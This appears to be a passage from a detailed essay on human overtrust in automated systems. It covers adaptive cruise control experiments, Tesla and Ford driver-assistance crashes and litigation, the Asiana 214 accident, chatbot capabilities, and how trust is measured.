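The three drivers who crashed in emergency stops may also not have held a false belief about the ACC. One second after the vehicle ahead starts to brake, it is doing about 93 km/h in a firm stop and 88 km/h in an emergency. A driver might know roughly what the ACC can manage, mistake the emergency for another firm stop, and realise too late. In Itoh's model, she would have misjudged the situation (S′), not the range of situations the system can handle (S_h). The instruction to use the ACC as much as possible may also have encouraged late braking. Itoh reported what driver 11 had expected, but he inferred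 the other three drivers' overtrust from their braking.

Itoh wrote that he had not verified the ripple effect quantitatively. He also wrote that it was unclear whether the overtrust he observed would occur on real roads, where adaptive cruise control may warn the driver when it reaches its limit.

Itoh's earlier microworld study suggests another way people can come to expect too much of a system. Three of its 33 participants came to trust the automation too much, all after switching it on by mistake and seeing it succeed, so they didn't have to extrapolate from easier tasks. A single success can strongly influence someone who has no other evidence. Someone who initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should raise her estimate from a half to two thirds after one success. If that success was lucky, she may never find out, because she may not try again.

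### Subordinates and machines

Itoh thought the ripple effect more or less inevitable, because people learn to trust one another in the same way. A supervisor gives a subordinate an easy task, sees him do it well, and then expects him to manage a harder one. Itoh argued that this is reasonable between people because the subordinate's skill gradually grows. An automated system's skill doesn't grow, so a person shouldn't raise her estimate of its limits just because it has done well so far.

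The argument leaves out another reason for extrapolating, which applies to both people and machines. Success at one task is evidence of abilities the person or machine already has. Suppose a driver doesn't know an ACC's braking limit and thinks every value from 0 to 0.5 G is equally likely. She gives it a 30% chance of being able to brake at 0.35 G. Then she sees it brake at 0.2 G. Its limit must lie between 0.2 and 0.5 G, and half of that range is above 0.35 G, so she should now give it a 50% chance. She has good reason to expect more of it in an emergency she has never seen, although the machine has not changed.

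After the first stop at 0.2 G, however, a driver learns nothing more about the ACC's braking limit from further stops at 0.2 G. Itoh's contrast between a human subordinate and an automated system holds up on this point. A subordinate who does the same task well for the eighteenth time may have become better at it, so his supervisor has some reason to try him on something harder. Itoh's drivers met their first firm stop on the second drive of the first day. From the 17 firm stops that followed, they could learn that the ACC was consistent, but they gained no new reason to think it could brake harder.

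Itoh's premise that machines don't grow was more reasonable in 2012 than it is now. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, combines ACC with automatic steering, and Tesla can change it remotely. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes an update to the whole fleet on 23 September 2016. Until then, a driver travelling above 45 mph could keep her hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first warning, depending on the conditions. After the update, she had three minutes if there was a vehicle ahead and two if there wasn't. After three warnings, the steering function switched off for an hour or until she restarted the car.

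Developers also retrain AI systems on new data, and a later version often succeeds where an earlier one failed. So a user who expects a system to do more next year may well be right, but not because it has worked well for her so far. The subordinate improves through the work his supervisor watches, whereas a car improves when its maker sends new software, which can also remove functions. After an update, some of what the user learned about the old version may be out of date, and she may not know which part.

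### The Williston crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph. It passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to motorways and other roads that traffic can enter and leave only by ramps, where vehicles don't normally cross in front of a driver. The restriction mattered because Autopilot, like rival systems of the time, could not reliably detect crossing traffic. Highway 27A had two lanes in each direction and a central strip, but it had junctions where vehicles could turn across the carriageway.

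The car let him use Autopilot there anyway. Its software even classed Highway 27A as a "preferred" road, on which it would cruise at up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip he had used Autopilot on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classed it as non-preferred but still allowed him to drive at 5 mph over the speed limit. Someone who hadn't studied the manual could easily have concluded that Autopilot was suitable for any road where it was available.

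His trip had lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. In those 37 minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total, and the longest stretch without detecting them was nearly six minutes. The car displayed a message seven times telling him to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of those messages. His last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he could have seen the lorry for up to 10.4 seconds.

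Investigators found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". They also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

His beliefs are less clear. The NTSB concluded that his pattern of use showed a lack of understanding of the system's limits, but it also wrote that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the manual. If he didn't know about the restriction and expected Autopilot to keep him safe on this road, he overtrusted it in range. If he knew and took the risk, he may not have overtrusted it. Investigators could not establish why he wasn't paying attention. The first 35 minutes or so with Autopilot could only have encouraged him, since it had apparently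 worked on two roads it wasn't meant for.

### Courts and regulators since Williston

Seven years later, in July 2023, a Tesla Model Y had the same kind of crash in Warrenton, Virginia, hitting the side of a lorry that was turning across a rural highway. It is one of the 956 crashes in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of those, it was at least five seconds.

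These figures show that drivers weren't watching the road, but not that they overestimated where Autopilot would work. NHTSA did suggest that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to think the system is more capable than it is. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot to install new software with more warnings and checks. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether this was enough, and Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reported that Tesla had notified the agency of 20 crashes since the update.

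An American jury has since considered Autopilot's use outside its designed conditions. In April 2019 George McGee was driving on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane rural road where people often park on the verge. He had Autopilot on and was pressing the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph it allowed there. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

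The case is unusual because the driver testified under oath about what he expected the system to do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that he was responsible for driving safely. Yet he testified that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), drawing on notes taken in the courtroom, reported that he said at trial he had grown very comfortable with the technology, perhaps too comfortable, as he "continued to have good, successful drives".

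McGee's account sounds like the ripple effect, although he gave it years later, when he had strong reason to present himself as misled and not just careless. He was right about stop signs but wrong about parked cars, which shows that a person can know some of a system's limits and be mistaken about others. His earlier drives had not all gone well, either. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he had often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again.

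Judge Beth Bloom found that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, in particular because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She let the jury decide whether Autopilot was defective for letting drivers switch it on where it wasn't designed to work. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces this issue back to the Williston crash. The plaintiffs' other main argument was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

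In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives the award as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and a further $200 million between them. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case is now before a federal appeals court, where Tesla argued in November that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict suggests that the jury accepted the argument about designed conditions, but we can't tell from it how much weight the jury gave that argument.

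Courts can't always tell which type of failure occurred. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot near Yokohama, Japan, accelerated into the scene of an earlier accident and killed a motorcyclist. *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) records that the criminal court convicted the driver but did not rule on whether Autopilot's obstacle detection was defective, because it was unclear whether the detection had malfunctioned or reached a functional limit. A driver who had expected the detection to work would have been wrong about its reliability if it malfunctioned, and about its range or purpose if it reached a limit.

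Itoh and his co-authors on that paper belonged to a committee of engineers and lawyers that staged a mock trial based on the crash. In the invented case, a car with driver assistance is following a lorry when the lorry changes lanes and reveals an object on the road. The car speeds up, and its driver swerves and overturns. An expert witness testified that when a system reliably detects the cars ahead every day, the driver may come to think that it detects anything ahead. Here trust spreads from one kind of object to another, whereas in his experiment Itoh had looked for trust spreading from gentle braking to hard braking.

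The mock court found no defect in the car's design. It held the maker and the dealer 40% responsible because they had explained the system's limits badly, and the driver 60% responsible. The Florida jury also put most of the blame on the driver, but it heard a stronger criticism than poor explanation, that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for.

### The designed conditions of a chatbot

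Autopilot's designers could specify the conditions in which it was meant to work. The NTSB lists examples of what a carmaker might specify, such as the type of road, the weather, the light and the range of speeds. The equivalent is much less clear for a general-purpose chatbot, which accepts almost any request a person can type.

A chatbot's designed conditions could be defined as every request its developer permits. Hardly anything would then fall outside those conditions, so a user could overtrust the chatbot in this way only by asking for something forbidden. Bad advice on an obscure point of Portuguese inheritance law would count as an ordinary malfunction, and a user who relied on it would have overestimated the chatbot's reliability.

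Another answer, to count only the tasks on which the developer has tested the chatbot, would put much ordinary use out of range because people ask for so many different things. Someone who rightly expected help with a wedding speech for two brothers who no longer speak to each other would be overtrusting the chatbot, unless the developer had tested something similar enough.

A third possibility is to define the designed conditions as whatever tasks the chatbot actually does well. This is probably closest to what users want to know, but it makes the definition circular. Any task the chatbot did badly would fall outside the designed conditions, so it could never do badly within them, and the first type of overtrust could not exist.

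Condition (ii) is easy to apply when a system's limits are clear. A chatbot with no internet access cannot look up this morning's train delays, and one that can read only the first 200 pages of a document cannot summarise the rest. A user who expects otherwise is like the driver who expects 0.35 G of braking from an ACC that can provide only 0.25 G. For most other requests, nobody seems to have specified the range, and users have to work it out from experience.

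Stops range from gentle to hard, and an adaptive cruise control (ACC) system that can brake at 0.2 G can normally brake at 0.1 G too. Drafting contracts, translating poems and checking sums don't fall on a single scale like that, so a system's success at one is weaker evidence that it will succeed at the others.

### How people generalise from an AI's successes

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a question, told them whether a language model had answered it correctly, and asked whether the model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks from two collections of test questions. People generalised in consistent ways, which a computer program could learn to predict.

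Vafa and his colleagues then asked how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, including GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weak model can answer three of ten questions. It fails so visibly that people trust it with only two, and it gets both right. A stronger model can answer eight, and it impresses people so much that they trust it with all ten. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $10, the weak model earns $2 and the strong one loses $12.

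The comparison between models is out of date, since current ones answer most questions of this kind correctly. But the mechanism applies beyond GPT-4, to any system whose successes lead people to give it tasks it can't do. Better models will cause less harm this way if their abilities grow faster than people's expectations, and more if expectations grow faster.

*Human Learning about AI* (2024), by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, helps to explain why people's expectations go wrong. In their experiments, people judged an AI partly by how hard a task is for humans. They took success at a task people find hard as strong evidence that the AI was good in general, and failure at one people find easy as strong evidence that it wasn't. This reasoning works well for humans, because a person who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add up a restaurant bill, but the tasks that are hard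 for an AI needn't be the ones that are hard for people.

Itoh describes trust spreading from easy situations to harder ones. With an AI, trust can also spread from hard tasks to easier ones. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a problem she couldn't may see no need to check whether it copied a list of phone numbers correctly. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) gives drivers little occasion for this mistake, because braking situations that are harder for the driver are also harder for the system.

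The same habit can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parents advice. Some of its unhelpful answers were close to what a person might have said and others were not, but the two kinds were equally uninformative about how good the chatbot was. Parents who saw the less human-like answers lost more trust in it and were less inclined to use it again.

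## Misunderstanding what a system does and how it works

The third type of overtrust, condition (iii) of Itoh's definition, is expecting a system to serve a purpose its designers did not intend. A driver who thinks adaptive cruise control (ACC) is meant to prevent collisions makes this mistake. Summaries of the third type often also include misunderstanding how the system works, but this is a different error, and a person can make either one without the other.

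### Function and mechanism

A thermostat keeps a room at the temperature someone has set. Many do this by switching the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Some people think that the dial works like a tap and that a higher setting makes the heat come faster.

Someone who believes this misunderstands how the thermostat works, but she understands what it does if she sets the dial to 20°C and leaves it there all winter. The room stays at 20°C, and her mistake makes no difference. But suppose she comes home to a cold house and turns the dial to 28°C so that the room will reach 20°C sooner. She now meets condition (iii), because she expects the thermostat to control how fast the room warms up, and it can't.

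A person can also understand how a system works but misunderstand what it does. Carmakers in Japan originally designed emergency braking to make a crash less severe, not to avoid it. A driver could have known that the system measured how fast he was closing on the car ahead and then applied the brakes, and still have thought it was meant to stop the car in time.

In Lee and Moray's dimensions of trust, a mistake about what a system does concerns purpose, and a mistake about how it works concerns process. Itoh ties condition (iii) to purpose alone, but drivers need to know about more than purpose. According to Inagaki, the driver of a partly automated car can supervise it only by understanding how the car carries out its functions, what their limits are, and how its automated systems may affect one another.

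A wrong idea of the mechanism becomes dangerous when it leads the user to expect the wrong behaviour in a situation they will meet. For example, Itoh suggested that a driver who repeatedly sees ACC succeed behind a *stopping* vehicle may expect the same behind a *stopped* one. He based this mainly on the one driver who hit the stationary queue, so it is only a plausible guess.

The two situations look alike to the driver because both end with a stationary car in front, but the sensor has recorded them differently. The ACC tracked the stopping vehicle while it was still moving, whereas it has only ever registered the stopped one as a stationary reflection, like a guardrail post. Similarly, Ford's ACC counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*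 (2026). A driver who thinks the sensor simply detects cars has no reason to expect a difference, but one who knows that it sorts objects by their movement could work out that the queue might be a problem.

### Is a stopped car outside ACC's limits or outside its job?

A driver who expects adaptive cruise control (ACC) to brake for a queue has either misunderstood what it does or overestimated its range, depending on how one describes its function. Some descriptions fit a particular system better than others.

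Itoh's simulated ACC could not detect stationary objects at any speed or in any weather, so it seems natural to treat braking for them as outside the system's purpose.

That description doesn't suit Ford's ACC, which is meant to brake for stopped cars, but only within a range of speeds. According to NHTSA, it is designed to detect both stationary and moving vehicles, but doesn't respond to stationary ones at 62 mph and above. (The NTSB puts the cut-off at 65 mph.) A faster car has to start braking further from a stopped vehicle, where its sensors are less reliable. Braking at a steady 0.3 G, a car needs about 143 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 191 metres from 75 mph.

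Even below the cut-off, braking depends on whether the sensors identify the object as a hazard. The expectation that ACC will brake for the car ahead can therefore fall under any of Itoh's three types of overtrust, or none.

| Situation | What the designers intended | Type of overtrust if the driver counts on braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these ACCs, following a car that brakes gently to a halt | To slow down | None, if she allows for the occasional failure |
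| Ford's ACC at 50 mph, approaching a stopped car | To slow down if the sensors are sure enough | First, if she thinks failures rarer than they are |
| Ford's ACC at 75 mph, approaching a stopped car | Not to respond | Second |
| Itoh's simulated ACC at any speed, approaching a stopped car | Not to respond | Third |

The table classifies the driver by the system she is using, but condition (iii) also depends on what she thinks the system is for. One way to find out is to ask whether she expects ACC to brake for other obstacles. If she expects it to brake for a fallen tree or a pedestrian as well, she probably thinks it is meant to prevent collisions. If she expects it to brake for stopped cars but no other obstacles, she may understand that it responds to vehicles and be wrong only about which ones.

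The remedies differ too. If a driver misunderstands the system's operating range, the car could display its limits, for instance with a symbol that appears above 65 mph, where ACC stops responding to stationary vehicles. The maker could also extend the range. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, began evaluating ACC in 2024, and its tests include approaches to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). A carmaker that wants a good rating therefore has a reason to design ACC to respond to stopped cars.

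The symbol would do little to help a driver who thinks ACC prevents collisions. She would learn one exception to that belief but still expect the system to brake for the tree. She needs to understand what the system is for. Itoh wrote in 2012 that nobody had established how to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, or whether better design could prevent it without training.

The function is also hard to explain. The simplest warning is that ACC never brakes for stopped cars, but in a Ford this is false below the cut-off speed. A driver who sees her car brake for a stopped van at 40 mph may decide that the warning was overcautious and ignore it at 75. Telling her that ACC sometimes brakes for stopped cars, but that she shouldn't count on it, is accurate but gives her less to act on.

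### What drivers believe

Researchers have long known that many drivers misunderstand how ACC treats stopped vehicles. Of the three early studies Itoh cites, Nilsson's simulator experiment is the most informative about safety because it links drivers' belief in the ACC to their failure to intervene.

Dickie and Boyle (2009) and Larsson (2011) show only that drivers misunderstood ACC, not that they overtrusted it. A driver who doesn't know that ACC doesn't respond to stopped cars doesn't necessarily expect it to brake for them. She may have no expectation either way and brake for them herself, as she always has.

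Ford found similar confusion while developing BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, according to which some drivers didn't understand certain features, stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings to take over. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that, in a trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if it lost the lane markings.

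That quarter had probably misunderstood how the system works. A system that steers by the painted lines can't steer when they disappear, but someone who thinks it sees the road as a person does would expect it to manage. In Ford's 2019 studies, more than half of participants either pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct a drift out of the lane. Unfortunately, the figure combines the two errors, and pressing the wrong button may just be clumsiness with an unfamiliar control.

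Ford told the Journal that it improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before launch, and that it has since found no signs of driver confusion in customer feedback or its own research. This is hard to reconcile with the complaints NHTSA collected, many of them from drivers who were surprised that the car didn't brake. Some had to brake hard, and in other cases the car's separate emergency braking activated. But people who complain are not a representative sample, so we can't infer from NHTSA's count what share of Ford's drivers would have been surprised.

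A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, asked owners of cars from three manufacturers about systems that steer and control speed together. According to the NTSB, the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Owners who were more comfortable treating it this way also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

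This comes closer to measuring reliance than the older surveys did, although the owners reported their own behaviour. It is less clear that the answers show misunderstanding, since someone can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving either because she thinks it is or because she knows it isn't and accepts the risk. The owners also thought it safer to do other things with the system on than while driving manually. They might be right, since a car that keeps its lane while the driver reads a message may be safer than one that doesn't, but leaving the message until later is safer than either.

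Other research measures what drivers do but not what they believe. In one study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, people using a system that required their hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. These drivers had presumably learned of the requirement from the warnings, if not before, so ignorance of it can't explain much of their behavior.

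### The BlueCruise investigation

The NTSB's final report on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, published in March 2026, shows how difficult it is to establish after a crash whether the driver misunderstood the system.

In San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. The road was straight and lit, and the driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. He had been following directions to a charging station on the car's screen, and an eye-tracking camera had prompted two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second in total. His final glance lasted 0.2 seconds, and he told the police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

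The NTSB concluded that inexperience with the car was not a factor. The driver had bought it new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown in conversation with Ford's staff that he knew the system. Investigators did not interview him themselves.

The driver may well have understood BlueCruise in general, but that doesn't mean he knew that ACC would not slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The owner's manual warned that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but it didn't mention this limit. He wouldn't have learned it from 11,000 miles of watching the car slow behind moving traffic either.

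The manual was not much clearer about the emergency braking, which is separate from ACC. It said the system could detect moving or stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum. It warned about vehicles without tail lights at night, but did not specifically discuss limits in responding to stationary vehicles. Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking of this generation to reach the confidence needed to act on a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. An owner who relied on the manual could reasonably have thought that the emergency brakes would respond to a stopped car that ACC missed.

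The second crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, at 3.16 a.m. A Mach-E doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stationary Toyota, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. The NTSB estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired. A picture taken by the car's camera two seconds before impact shows what looks like a phone in her hand. The car's recorder first registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the crash, when it was about 15 metres away.

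Investigators obtained no information about how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise, so the evidence doesn't show whether unfamiliarity contributed to her crash. Yet the NTSB states in its discussion that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. Its formal findings are more careful and rule out the driver's experience with the car as a factor only in the San Antonio crash.

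The NTSB attributed both drivers' distraction partly to overreliance, which it defines as using an automated system without properly monitoring it or in situations it wasn't designed for. That definition doesn't require a false belief, so the finding is compatible with almost any view the drivers may have held about stopped cars, and the crashes don't prove that people misunderstand ACC. They better fit the NTSB's more general account, in which drivers learn from experience that the system copes with conditions such as a straight road and light traffic, and gradually stop watching. The San Antonio road was straight, and traffic was light.

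Both cars had the first version of BlueCruise. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the NTSB found even the latest versions would not have prevented the crashes. Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with the system, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

### Asiana Flight 214

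Even people who have read the manual can misunderstand how a system works. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The aircraft had an autopilot, which controlled its path, and an autothrottle, which controlled engine thrust and could hold a chosen airspeed. According to the NTSB's reconstruction of the approach, the crew let the aircraft get well above the normal path to the runway. The pilot who was flying wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed", which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb.

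He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a state called HOLD, in which it no longer controls airspeed. He then pointed the nose down. From then on, only the crew could keep the aircraft from becoming too slow, but they did not monitor the airspeed adequately and were late in abandoning the landing when they saw they were too low and too slow.

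The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, includes the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". It also lists a contributing factor, the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew had relied too much on automated systems "without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014)).

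A pilot who relies on an autothrottle to hold the airspeed is right about its function. This crew misunderstood the mechanism, in particular how one automated system affects another, an item on Inagaki's list that a driver of an ordinary car may never have to think about. As a result, the crew had a false expectation about what the autothrottle would do next.

Itoh's conditions can describe the pilot's expectation in two ways. If the autothrottle has one function, holding speed, then it doesn't perform that function in HOLD, and the pilot overestimated the range of conditions in which it does. If each mode has its own function, he expected HOLD to do something it doesn't do. The second description seems more useful for design, because the display shows the pilot which mode is active, but this helps him only if he knows what the mode means.

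The pilot may simply have failed to notice the change of mode. Someone who knows that HOLD doesn't control airspeed can still miss the word on a busy approach, and he has then misjudged the current situation rather than misunderstood the system. The criticism of the training and documentation suggests that misunderstanding also played a part, but the two errors are difficult to separate when nobody asks the pilot at the time what he believes.

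### What a product name promises

Aircraft had autopilots long before Tesla used the word, and trained pilots supervise them. By that standard, "Autopilot" is a fairly modest name for a system that steers a car while the driver watches. But most drivers have never flown an aircraft, and many may think the name means the car drives itself.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations over Tesla's marketing in November 2023. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December 2025 that the department had adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* quotes the department's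 explanation that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla ran the advertisements and still can't.

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV softened this and gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot", according to Electrek's *tesla avoids 30 day california sales suspension after dropping misleading autopilot marketing* (2026). In January 2026 Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and on 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would keep its licences. Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving" but clarifies that the driver must supervise it.

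The case settles what Tesla may call its products in California, but not how much the names changed what drivers expected or how they drove. The IIHS survey can't settle this either. Owners' attitudes varied widely between manufacturers, but the systems differed in how they steered and monitored the driver as well as in name, and different kinds of people bought the cars. To isolate the effect of the name, an experimenter would have to describe or demonstrate the same system to everyone, vary only what it is called, and compare what people expect of it. Showing an effect on reliance would also require letting them drive.

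A clearer name would correct only some expectations. George McGee, the driver in the Florida case, accepted that Autopilot did not make his car self-driving, as the disclaimer says, but he still expected it to stop for a parked car. The NTSB wrote that marketing may contribute to drivers' misperceptions, but it also thought that instructions and warnings have limited effect, and it preferred designs that keep the driver involved.

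### Where a chatbot's answers come from

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) has a job that can be described in one sentence, but people use the same chatbot for many different jobs, and its answers reveal little about how it produced them. A language model builds an answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Because of how the model is trained, the likely continuation is often correct. A user may instead think the chatbot looks up each answer in a large store of documents.

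For many questions, this mistake is as harmless as the tap theory of the thermostat. A chatbot can correctly answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia whether or not it looks it up. The mistake matters when the two mechanisms fail in different ways. A document that someone looks up may be wrong or out of date, but it exists, whereas a model that composes text can cite a document that doesn't. A lawyer who thinks the chatbot works like a librarian might ask it for court decisions about leaking roofs and check whether each one is still valid, but not whether it is real, because she assumes the chatbot looked them up when, for this answer, it retrieved nothing.

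Many chatbots can now also search the web, so the librarian theory is right about some answers and wrong about others in the same conversation. A traveller asks when a museum opens, and the chatbot searches and gives a link. He then asks who designed the building, and it answers in the same tone without searching. His position is a little like that of the pilot in San Francisco, because the system has changed how it works. Unless he notices the missing link and knows what it means, he will rely on both answers equally.

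Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee that someone will judge its abilities accurately. Someone who has learned that a language model "only predicts text" may conclude that it can't solve a difficult equation, when it very likely can. So a survey that asks people how chatbots produce answers can show misunderstanding, but it can't by itself show overtrust, let alone reliance. For that, researchers would need to learn whether people who believe that a chatbot looks up its answers check fewer of the references it gives them.

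A machine's human-like manner may also encourage people to expect functions it lacks. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish trust in the information a robot gives from trust in what it can physically do. They point out that trust in information depends partly on trusting the sender's intentions, and that some people attribute intentions to robots. They cite the view that people who treat machines as human deceive themselves and "imagine greater competence than is actually present". They respond that designers should allow for this tendency and counteract it where it could mislead, as with a robot designed to seem empathetic.

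Their article sets out a research agenda and lists the role of human-likeness among the questions that still need study. It also describes an experiment in which a highly human-like robot got participants to obey morally controversial requests that broke rules set beforehand. The experiment shows a change in behaviour, but participants might also have obeyed a less human-like machine in the same laboratory. Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment with parents is more directly relevant to chatbots, because the human-likeness of unhelpful answers affected at least whether people intended to rely on the chatbot again. But that experiment varied the kind of mistake the chatbot made, not how warmly or personally it spoke.

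The way a system talks could matter most when it uses a phrase that has a practical meaning between people. When a human assistant apologises for a mistake and promises not to repeat it, the promise is some evidence that he will be more careful. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but unless it can store the correction, the next conversation will start without it. A user who believed the promise will have stopped checking for that mistake.

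## Measuring overtrust

Overtrust means expecting more of a system than it can do, so researchers have to measure both the person's expectations and the system's capabilities. If a driver says that adaptive cruise control (ACC) responds to 999 out of 1,000 slowing vehicles, her estimate may be accurate for her own car but far too high for a rented one.

Each of Itoh's three types needs its own pair of measurements:

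- First type (reliability): how often the user thinks the system fails in a given situation, and how often it really fails there.
- Second type (range): the situations in which the user expects the system to work, and the situations its designers had in mind.
- Third type (misunderstanding): the job the user thinks the system does, and the job it really does.

The facts about the system can be as hard to establish as the user's beliefs. An experimenter sets the failure rate in a simulator, but measuring the rate of rare failures on the road takes a great deal of driving. If an ACC follows 3,000 moving vehicles without losing one, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that it loses fewer than about one in 1,000. The tester can't tell from this result whether a driver who puts the rate at one in 5,000 overtrusts the system.

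### Trust questionnaires

Most studies measure only the person's side, and they usually do it with a questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed the most widely used one, which they published in a journal in 2000. They started from words, not from a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped to assemble a list, and 120 other people rated how closely 96 of the words were related to trust or distrust. Thirty more people then compared the 30 strongest words in all 435 possible pairs. Ten of them did so with automated systems in mind, and their ratings produced the groups of similar words behind the scale's 12 statements. ("Overtrust" was among the 96 words but not among the final 30.)

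Five of the 12 statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and then average all 12 ratings.

A high average trust rating doesn't show overtrust, because it doesn't measure what the system can do. Two people might both rate their kitchen scales 6 out of 7, but only one is right to if her scales are accurate to the gram and the other person's are 50 grams out. A 6 also doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. The statement "The system is reliable" doesn't specify a situation, so a driver can agree strongly while thinking only of ordinary motorway traffic.

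A fall in the average trust score is also ambiguous. If the average drops from 5.8 to 4.9 after drivers have a lesson on the limits of ACC, they may have overtrusted it before the lesson, or they may have trusted it about the right amount and now trust it too little.

Later studies tested how well the scale measures trust itself. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car, one performing well and the other badly. The chatbot scored 4.57 for trust when it answered simple questions correctly and 2.00 when it made mistakes such as calling the sky brown. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, got similar results with written descriptions. A medical app described as performing well averaged 4.66, and one described as performing badly averaged 2.66.

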